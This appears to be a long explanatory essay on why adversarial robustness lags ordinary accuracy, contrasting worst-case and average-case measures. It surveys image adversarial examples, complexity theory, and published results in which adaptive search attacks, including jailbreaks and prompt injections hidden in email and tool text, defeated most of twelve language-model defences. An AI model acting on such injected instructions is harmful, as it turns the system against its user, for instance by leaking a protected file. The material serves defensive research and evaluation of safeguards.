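# Worst-case and average-case performance: does the difference explain which AI gaps resist scaling?

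## The claim and the terms it uses

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working correctly while someone searches for inputs that break it. It has been an open research problem since 2013, while the error rates of the same kinds of system on ordinary inputs have fallen steeply. By 2024, the best classifiers correctly labelled about 100% of the ordinary test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Accuracy falls when an attacking program may shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, a change too small for most viewers to notice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a best accuracy of 74% under such an attack, with a network trained specifically to resist it.

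One explanation of the contrast is that the two percentages measure different things, and that larger models and more computing power mainly improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. On this view, robustness has remained unsolved because researchers judge it by the worst input an attacker can find, while they judged other abilities by average performance. Whether this explanation is right depends largely on what each measure counts.

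### Two measures of one system

Average-case performance is how often a system succeeds on random inputs from a stated distribution, such as the pool of photographs its training and test images came from. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the most damaging input in a stated set of allowed inputs. Both depend on the error set, the set of all inputs for which the system gives a wrong or forbidden output.

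Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, defined both measures in terms of the error set $E$. Average-case performance under a distribution $q$ is $P_{x\sim q}[x \notin E]$, the probability that a random input falls outside the error set. Worst-case performance is $P_{x\sim p}[d(x,E) > \epsilon]$, the probability that an input from the ordinary distribution $p$ is farther than $\epsilon$ from its nearest error. Average-case performance therefore depends on the error set's probability and worst-case performance on its distance from ordinary inputs, and a set with very low probability can still lie near almost all ordinary inputs.

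Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial task in which this happens. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space a point lay on. After training, it made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But a program that searched for mistakes by moving points along the sphere still found them. On the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the mistakes were an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

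Training does not count errors directly. It lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled inputs. The average-case loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked instead with a worst-case loss:

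$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is an alteration and $S$ is the set of allowed alterations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than 8/255. The worst-case loss is calculated by finding the highest loss that any allowed alteration causes on each photograph, then averaging over photographs. It is never lower than the average-case loss, provided that $S$ includes leaving the photograph unaltered. It is still an average over photographs because this attacker can alter the photographs but not choose them. Someone typing to a chatbot chooses the whole input, so the worst case there is no longer an average, and one bad input is enough to make the worst-case loss high.

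Lowering the average-case loss can worsen the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues started a simple network on the sphere task from parameters that produced no errors, then trained it in the ordinary way. The average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 training steps a search could find errors.

### What an attacker may do, and how to count success

A worst case is defined only relative to a set of allowed inputs. A threat model specifies that set by stating what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as the usual parts of a threat model, and argues that without them a claim to have a working defence is often either untestable or trivially false. For example, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change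 every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label, so a claim to withstand that attacker would be trivially false.

Real attackers face different limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) arranges them on a range from changes no viewer could detect to any input at all. In between is a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, who can crop or refilm the picture as long as the audience can still follow the fight. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has access to its internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

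An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within the threat model, to make the system fail. Gilmer and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is based on an original. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires a modified sample. The two main forms of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads so that the system acts against its user.

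Researchers report the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly after each has been attacked. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attacker causes the intended failure. For classification, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it already made are not counted as successful attacks. By this measure, an attack that lowers a network's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8% has a success rate of about 48% (41.5 points out of 87.3). The rate per attempt can differ widely from the rate per input, since an attacker may try the same input many times.

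Both figures are biased in the defender's favour, because finding the most damaging input exactly is usually infeasible and a test counts only the failures that one particular attack found. A better attack can therefore lower a model's measured robust accuracy even if the model has not changed.

### Origins, adversarial training and scaling laws

People were already evading learned spam filters in the 2000s, but the current line of research goes back to two papers from 2013. In one of them, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, present version online since 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their method uses the gradient of the detector's score to change a file in the direction that lowers the score fastest, until the file passes as harmless. They warned that ordinary performance tests could not reliably show whether such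 a system was secure.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For every image and every network they studied, they found a barely visible alteration that changed the network's label. On handwritten digits, these alterations reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise roughly sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues pictured the errors as "pockets" around ordinary images that random sampling seldom hits but optimisation reaches easily.

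Adversarial training is an attempt to minimise the worst-case loss directly by training a model on attacks that a program generates against it as it learns. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the program starts from a small random alteration of a training image. It shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats these two steps. The network then learns to label the altered image correctly, and the cycle starts again with the updated network. On CIFAR-10, this gave the 45.8% accuracy under attack in the example above, but accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training.

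The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single-step attack and a generous limit on the alterations, the network learned to handle that attack but showed no robustness to a multi-step one. Strong attacks take more compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary step. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, raise a deeper difficulty: the developer must know the set $S$ in advance. A pixel limit can define it for photographs, but nobody can list every rewording of a forbidden request. Developers of language models therefore train against the attacks they know of, and attackers then find others.

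A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error or loss changes with model size, data or compute. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict models they have not yet built. A common form is

$$L(N,M) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + L_{\infty},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the amount of training data, and the remaining symbols are constants that come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, a model four times as large would halve the first term. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of scaling gets below. The loss on the left is normally the average-case loss, so a scaling law of the usual sort predicts nothing about the worst case. One can fit the same form to a model under attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues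 did for CIFAR-10, and their curve levels off near 90% accuracy.

### The claim in four premises

Zaremba and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, come close to stating the claim. They call robustness "one of the few stubborn problems" and write that scaling up pretraining, which improved many other applications, has brought it limited gains if any. They also repeat a remark by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini about his own field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Two years earlier the research nonprofit FAR.AI had published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which raised the possibility that worst-case robustness would go on lagging behind average-case capabilities. Those are statements about a lag. The full claim also gives its cause, and it needs four premises:

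1. Scaling, meaning an increase in model size, data or compute, in training or at the time of use, reliably lowers average-case error.
2. An attacker's success depends on whether a reachable failure exists and on what it costs to find, and not on the average error rate.
3. Scaling at feasible rates does not remove failures, or raise the cost of finding them, fast enough to defeat search.
4. The gaps that closed were gaps in average-case performance, so the measure, and not the difficulty of the task, explains the record.

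Premise 1 is the least disputed, although Howe and colleagues point to earlier studies in which larger models did worse on particular problems. Premise 2 looks almost like a definition, but its mention of cost matters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many real security mechanisms work only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A system can therefore contain failures and still be safe in practice. The last clause of premise 2 is more questionable, because Ford and colleagues found that an image classifier's error rate under random noise predicts fairly well the distance to its nearest adversarial error. If so, an attacker could use average error in noisy conditions to judge whether a search is likely to succeed, even if average error on clean photographs is no help.

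Premise 3 is a claim about measured rates. The word "feasible" matters because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to bring CIFAR-10 classifiers to human performance under attack, which would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years.

Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold, because robustness might be both a worst-case measure and a harder task. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs far more capacity to classify images well under attack than to classify ordinary ones, and they argue that the boundary it must learn between classes is more complicated. So even on CIFAR-10, where the photographs and labels are the same under both measures, changing the measure may also change the difficulty, and the two explanations are harder to separate than premise 4 implies.

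### A strong and a weak reading

Premise 3 can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, scaling never helps against search. If the threat model and the attacker's budget are fixed, attack success should stay the same when the model or its compute grows. One dependable exception would refute this, and there are already candidates. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models more time to reason before answering, with no adversarial training for those tasks, and in many of their tests the attack success rate fell towards zero. It did not fall in the same way for harmful requests where the rules were ambiguous, because the attacking program often found a wording that did not clearly break the rules.

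The weak reading is that scaling helps, but far more slowly than it lowers average error, and too slowly to keep up with the compute attackers can use. It predicts that attacks will need more compute as models grow, but that the attacker will keep the advantage. Howe and colleagues measured something close to this on a spam-filtering task. They plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute a defender uses for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must double its own to maintain that success rate. The slope was below 1 at every model size they tried, so the attacker needed less than double. A slope that stayed above 1 as models grew would count against the weak reading.

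Unlike the strong reading, the weak one also allows that the problem could end. The attacker's advantage in the spam experiments shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually need fewer resources than attack if the trend continues. The FAR.AI article would call robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a low bar. It gives a 20% chance that robustness will be solved in this sense before AI transforms society, 45% that it will be solved afterwards, and 35% that it never will be.

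## Hard tests, rare failures and attackers who adapt

The claim's second premise is about an attacker's success, but people also use "worst case" when nobody is attacking, to mean a freak accident, an unfamiliar kind of input or a very hard exam. A system can get better at handling any of these while attackers remain as successful as before.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's incoming email and must never send the payroll file to an outsider. Its error set is every message that would make it send the file to one. The four situations below have the same error set and differ only in where the messages come from.

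### One error set in four situations

Suppose one in a million of the messages customers ordinarily send falls in the error set. A company that receives 1,000 messages a day can then expect a leak about once every three years. This is a rare failure that happens by chance, like a driverless car's collision on an ordinary road. It counts towards average-case performance, and a long enough trial would show how often it happens.

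Next, the company opens a branch in Brazil, and one in 10,000 Portuguese messages falls in the error set. At 1,000 Portuguese messages a day, a leak occurs about every ten days. Researchers call this change in inputs a distribution shift. Average performance is worse because the mix of messages has changed, although no sender is looking for a failure.

A testing firm might instead collect 500 messages that made last year's assistants leak files, and count how many still work. The result is an average over those 500 messages, not a worst case, even though the firm picked each one for difficulty. If none of them is in this assistant's error set, the assistant scores 100%, however many other messages that set contains. If a few are, the developer can train on similar messages until the score is perfect, which is one reason high scores on hard exams are poor evidence of how well an assistant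 resists attackers. A static attack is usually a fixed exam of this kind, in the form of a stored list of attack prompts.

An attacker sends a message, reads the reply, changes the wording and tries again. The attacker does not draw messages at random, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer determines how long a leak will take. That depends on whether rewording can produce a message in the error set, and on how much the replies help the attacker find one.

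In ordinary software, a hash table stores items in numbered buckets so that a program can find them quickly, but it becomes very slow if all the items land in one bucket. With $b$ buckets and $n$ items, the probability that they all land in the same bucket by chance is $(1/b)^{n-1}$, or $10^{-27}$ for ten items and 1,000 buckets. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, made it happen on purpose. After about an hour of computing, they had roughly 100,000 strings for attacking each of two versions of the programming language Perl. Each version took almost two hours to load the strings meant for it, but only two seconds to load those meant for the other version.

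A program can protect its hash tables by picking the hash function at random and keeping the choice secret, so that an attacker cannot predict which strings will collide. Crosby and Wallach point out that this protection is provable. A large gap between average and worst case therefore does not have to be permanent.

### Worst-case and average-case complexity

Theoretical computer scientists draw the same distinction for running time. Suppose an algorithm $A$ takes time $C_A(x)$ on input $x$, and $X_n$ is the set of inputs of size $n$. The worst-case complexity is $\max_{x\in X_n} C_A(x)$. The average-case complexity under a distribution $\mu_n$ is the expected value $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_n}[C_A(x)]$.

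Average running time is a fragile measure because a few very slow inputs can dominate it. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) therefore uses a definition from Leonid Levin, under which an algorithm is efficient on average if the probability that it needs more than time $T$ is at most $p(n)/T^c$, for some polynomial $p$ and some constant $c>0$. The algorithm may take extremely long on some inputs, but the longer it takes, the rarer those inputs must be. This is good enough for a user whose inputs are random, since slow ones will seldom come up, but it gives no protection against someone who can choose a slow input.

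For many important problems, the size of the gap between worst-case and average-case performance is an open question. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of SAT, but the hard cases might be so rare that an efficient algorithm can handle nearly all the cases people want to solve.

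*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how little is settled even for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that contains NP. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if all problems in the hierarchy are easy on average, then all of them have worst-case algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is still far from efficient. Goldberg and colleagues proved that one common family of proof techniques cannot close the remaining gap. For certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, mathematicians have proved that the average case is as hard as the worst case of a related problem. Cryptographers value such proofs because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys resist attack.

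The closest parallel to an attacker who adapts is a theorem in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007). It applies to any efficient algorithm that tries to decide SAT but is sometimes wrong. Given the algorithm's description, a procedure quickly produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong.

The procedure uses the algorithm's own answers to find a mistake. It first writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the algorithm, used to search for solutions, misses some satisfiable formula of a given length. The algorithm does miss one, so answering "no" to this formula is a mistake. If the algorithm answers "yes", the procedure fixes the variables one at a time and runs the algorithm on each shorter formula. Either two answers contradict each other, which exposes a mistake, or the procedure finds the missed formula.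 It then runs the same search on the missed formula, where the algorithm must make a mistake.

This attack works only against the algorithm whose description it was given. Gutfreund and colleagues also produced a single source of formulas that is hard for every efficient algorithm, but they had to allow the generator slightly more than polynomial time, the usual limit for an efficient algorithm. In their proofs, the attack on a known algorithm doesn't need this extra time.

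If NP is hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm for a problem such as SAT can do well on every distribution of inputs that anyone could efficiently generate, now or in future. This result is relevant to the email assistant too. Guaranteeing that it will cope with every possible shift in its mail is as demanding as guaranteeing that it will withstand attack, because the possible shifts include mail from attackers.

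### Smoothed analysis

Some algorithms have a very bad worst case that never seems to occur in practice. The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which maximizes a quantity, such as a factory's profit, within limits such as machine hours and materials. The limits define a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result at each step. Mathematicians have constructed problems that take exponentially many steps for almost every fixed rule for choosing the next corner. People have still relied on the method since 1947.

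Average-case analysis gave only a partial explanation. By about 1980 researchers had proved that the method is fast on random problems, but real problems do not look random. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the two. An adversary picks the input, and chance then alters it slightly:

$$\max_{x\in X_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[C_A(x+\sigma\lVert x\rVert g)\big].$$

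Here $g$ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the size of the input and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the formula becomes the worst case. When $\sigma$ is so large that the noise swamps the input, it becomes an average case. A shorter paper, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describes smoothed complexity as the highest peak left after slightly blurring a plot of running time against input. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes smoothed time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\sigma$. The inputs that make it slow are so isolated that a small disturbance usually moves a problem away from them.

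Spielman and Teng note that the neighbourhood of any single input makes up an exponentially small share of a typical average, so even a very strong average-case result implies nothing about performance there. This applies directly to learned systems, because a photograph and all its barely visible alterations form such a neighbourhood.

The order of events also matters for AI systems. In smoothed analysis, random noise is added after the adversary chooses the input, as if a faulty connection garbled a few letters of every email before the assistant read it. An attacker who uploads a file controls every bit of it, so the system receives it without random changes unless the defender adds them. Several developers of image classifiers did add noise, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the resulting defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

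One of these defences resized each image to a random size and added random padding around it. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues searched for alterations that worked on average over the random choices, which amounts to maximising a smoothed measure like the one above. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random draws. Secret randomness protects a hash table because it scatters the strings an attacker has prepared, but here the classifier kept getting the altered images wrong however they were resized and padded.

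Other parts of the theory do not transfer to trained networks. The theorems describe how running time grows with input size, but a trained network has a fixed size and fails by giving wrong answers. There is also no exact definition of a right answer to a request for harmful help, as there is for SAT. Most importantly, the proof that a SAT algorithm's mistakes are easy to find relies on giving the algorithm a question about its own mistakes, which an image classifier cannot take as input. Researchers therefore have to determine by experiment how easily an attacker can find a learned system's failures.

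### Why the attacker moves second

Such a trial needs an assumption about what the attacker knows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. In the translation in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the second is that the method "must not need to be kept secret", so security should depend on the key alone. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same principle as "The enemy knows the system."

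The assumption is cautious but plausible. A criminal can buy the same email assistant as the company, practise on it at home for months, and send the company a message only after finding one that works. The developer has to choose a defence before any of this begins. Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that none exists. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to start again.

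They also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

### Image defences that passed their own tests

Past defences against adversarial examples show how much the choice of test matters. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a pattern of defences being published and then defeated was already visible when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten out of ten proposed detectors.

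Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step that has no gradient, randomising the input or passing it through a very long computation. An attack that follows the gradient stops making progress against such a defence, so the measured accuracy looks high even though misclassified inputs are still as close to the original ones as before. Athalye and colleagues worked around the useless gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, fell from a reported 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

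The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had reported. Adding to adversarial training could even weaken a defence. One team recoded the pixels, trained against its own attack and reported 80% accuracy. A better attack reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

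Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked thirteen defences from major conferences, almost all already tested this way, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. For most, accuracy fell to that of the same classifier with no defence.

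Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, which made the attack static rather than adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues selected defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't estimate the failure rate across the whole field. However, they chose the list beforehand and reported every case. Developers replied in twelve cases and accepted that the attack worked. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

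### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers went back to static tests with language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complained that most developers tested their defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with stored prompts, or with generic attacks that used little computing power. The group judged this worse than the practice with image classifiers a decade earlier.

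They tested twelve published defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the text the model receives.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

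The attacks used four kinds of search. Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose changes of wording. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model learns from rewards for successful prompts. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth kind relied on people, more than 500 of whom joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly propose inputs, score them and build on the best. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the methods they expected to work against it, so no defence faced all four.

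Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with stored attacks to 96% with search. Circuit Breakers failed in 100% of cases and RPO in up to 98%. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as chat and calendars while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models they used.

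| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
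| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every stored attack, like the email assistant that scores 100% on its exam, but search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The stored attacks gave no way to tell whether the model was secure or which defences helped. Spotlighting reduced search's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed dropped from 74% to 39%.

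The human participants defeated every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and evolutionary search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, this compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most attempts failed. In the challenge with MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. That rate might be tolerable for a company that met such messages only by chance, but the contestants could keep trying.

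Some conditions favoured the attacker. The search program could see how confident each filter was, which a real attacker often cannot. Knowing how the defence worked helped less than one might expect. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search had a 76% success rate without this knowledge and 95% with full knowledge.

Other groups report the same pattern, though their numbers differ. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defences against prompt injection, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attack on a small Qwen model succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over defences, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. That difference may be too large, because the adaptive attacks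 ran on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable and the static ones ran on 420 cases.

### How much effort to allow the attacker

Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-equipped attacker because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. A developer might object that no real attacker has unlimited time and that any defence will fail a test that grants it. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but they distinguish cryptographic hardness from a few days of computing. Trying every 128-bit key would take about $3\times10^{38}$ guesses, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. A defence that gives way after 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not comparably secure. Athalye and colleagues made a similar point about image classifiers,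 arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The evolutionary search was also limited to 800 attempts per scenario. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 attempts against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58 against an undefended GPT-5 Mini and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with the MELON defence. The newer model and the defence increased the number of attempts needed, but one patient person could still send 110 messages in an afternoon.

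The objection still has some force when the cost of an attack is in between. If the payroll file is worth $5,000 to a thief, an attack that costs $50,000 doesn't threaten the company, even though a cryptographer would not call the system secure. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they leave the question of what a strong attack costs to later work.

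### Defences that have held so far

Adversarial training is the image defence with the longest record of surviving adaptive attacks. It preserves only modest accuracy within one threat model, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the protection does not transfer to others.

For language models, the defences that have held take a decision away from the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A similar check could block any outgoing message from the email assistant that contains the payroll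 file. The assistant's error set would be as large as before, but a mistake by the model would no longer be enough to cause a leak. This works because the company knows exactly what must not leave, whereas no list covers every kind of harmful advice.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which adaptive attackers tried to get unauthorised actions approved. None of the 12 attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level. The developers also ran the test themselves, as did most developers of the defences that later failed.

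The most ambitious design of this type is CaMeL, in which the assistant fixes its plan of action before it reads any outside text, so that hidden instructions cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left it out of their tests because their attack was certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They added that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, because an assistant that must decide what to do next from the content of an email cannot plan everything beforehand. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar designs against an attacker who knows their rules and can optimise the attack to get around them. As of June 2026, it was not known whether the designs would withstand such an attacker.

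## How search turns a low error rate into a dependable failure

An attacker can shorten the years-long wait for the email assistant's one-in-a-million mistake by sending far more messages, or by using each reply to choose a better next message. Elementary probability describes the first method. The second is harder to analyse, but for image classifiers a geometric result relates the error rate to how much an attacker has to change an image to cause an error.

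### Repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts come to nothing with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k \approx 1-e^{-pk},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. If $p$ is 0.1%, a single attempt hardly ever works, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a failure. Lowering $p$ to 0.01% reduces that chance to 9.5%, and 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Only the product $pk$ matters, so a tenfold fall in the error rate costs the attacker ten times as many attempts.

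By the same formula, $p$ could still be as high as about $3/k$ at the 95% confidence level after $k$ attempts without a success. Anthropic published its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a system card in February 2026. VentureBeat reports from that card that a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Its $p$ could still be 1.5%, and at that rate another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

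Repeating the same message can be enough for the attacker, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, at the default setting for randomness. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. Automated judges gave figures of 50%, 80% and 100%, the last from a judge that only looked for missing refusal phrases. Repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes as well as the model's. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 of them.

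Repetition also helps people who use models for honest work. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries and a program can check proofs, the user can keep trying until one passes. A defender, however, fails if the model refuses 999 times and then gives the attacker what they wanted on the thousandth try. Even if the model's error rate is the same in both situations, the user needs only one success in $k$ attempts, while the defender needs all $k$ to succeed.

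### Requests that differ in difficulty

Measured success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

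The most likely reason is that $p$ varies from one target to another. Suppose a list of forbidden requests has four equal groups, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The average is 2.8%. If every request had that average probability, 200 attempts on each would leave only 0.4% of the requests without a single success. With the four groups, that share is 48%, because the attempts succeed on nearly all requests in the first group and most in the second, but on few in the other two.

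For a continuous spread of probabilities with density $f(p)$, the unbroken share after $k$ attempts on each request is

$$U(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

For any single request, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. But after $k$ attempts, most requests with $p$ well above $1/k$ have been broken and most with $p$ well below $1/k$ have not, so $U(k)$ is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/k$. If the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, that share is proportional to $k^{-b}$, a power law. For example, when $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $U(k)$ is exactly $1/(k+1)$. Ten attempts then leave 9% of requests unbroken, compared with 0.1% if $p$ were one half for every request.

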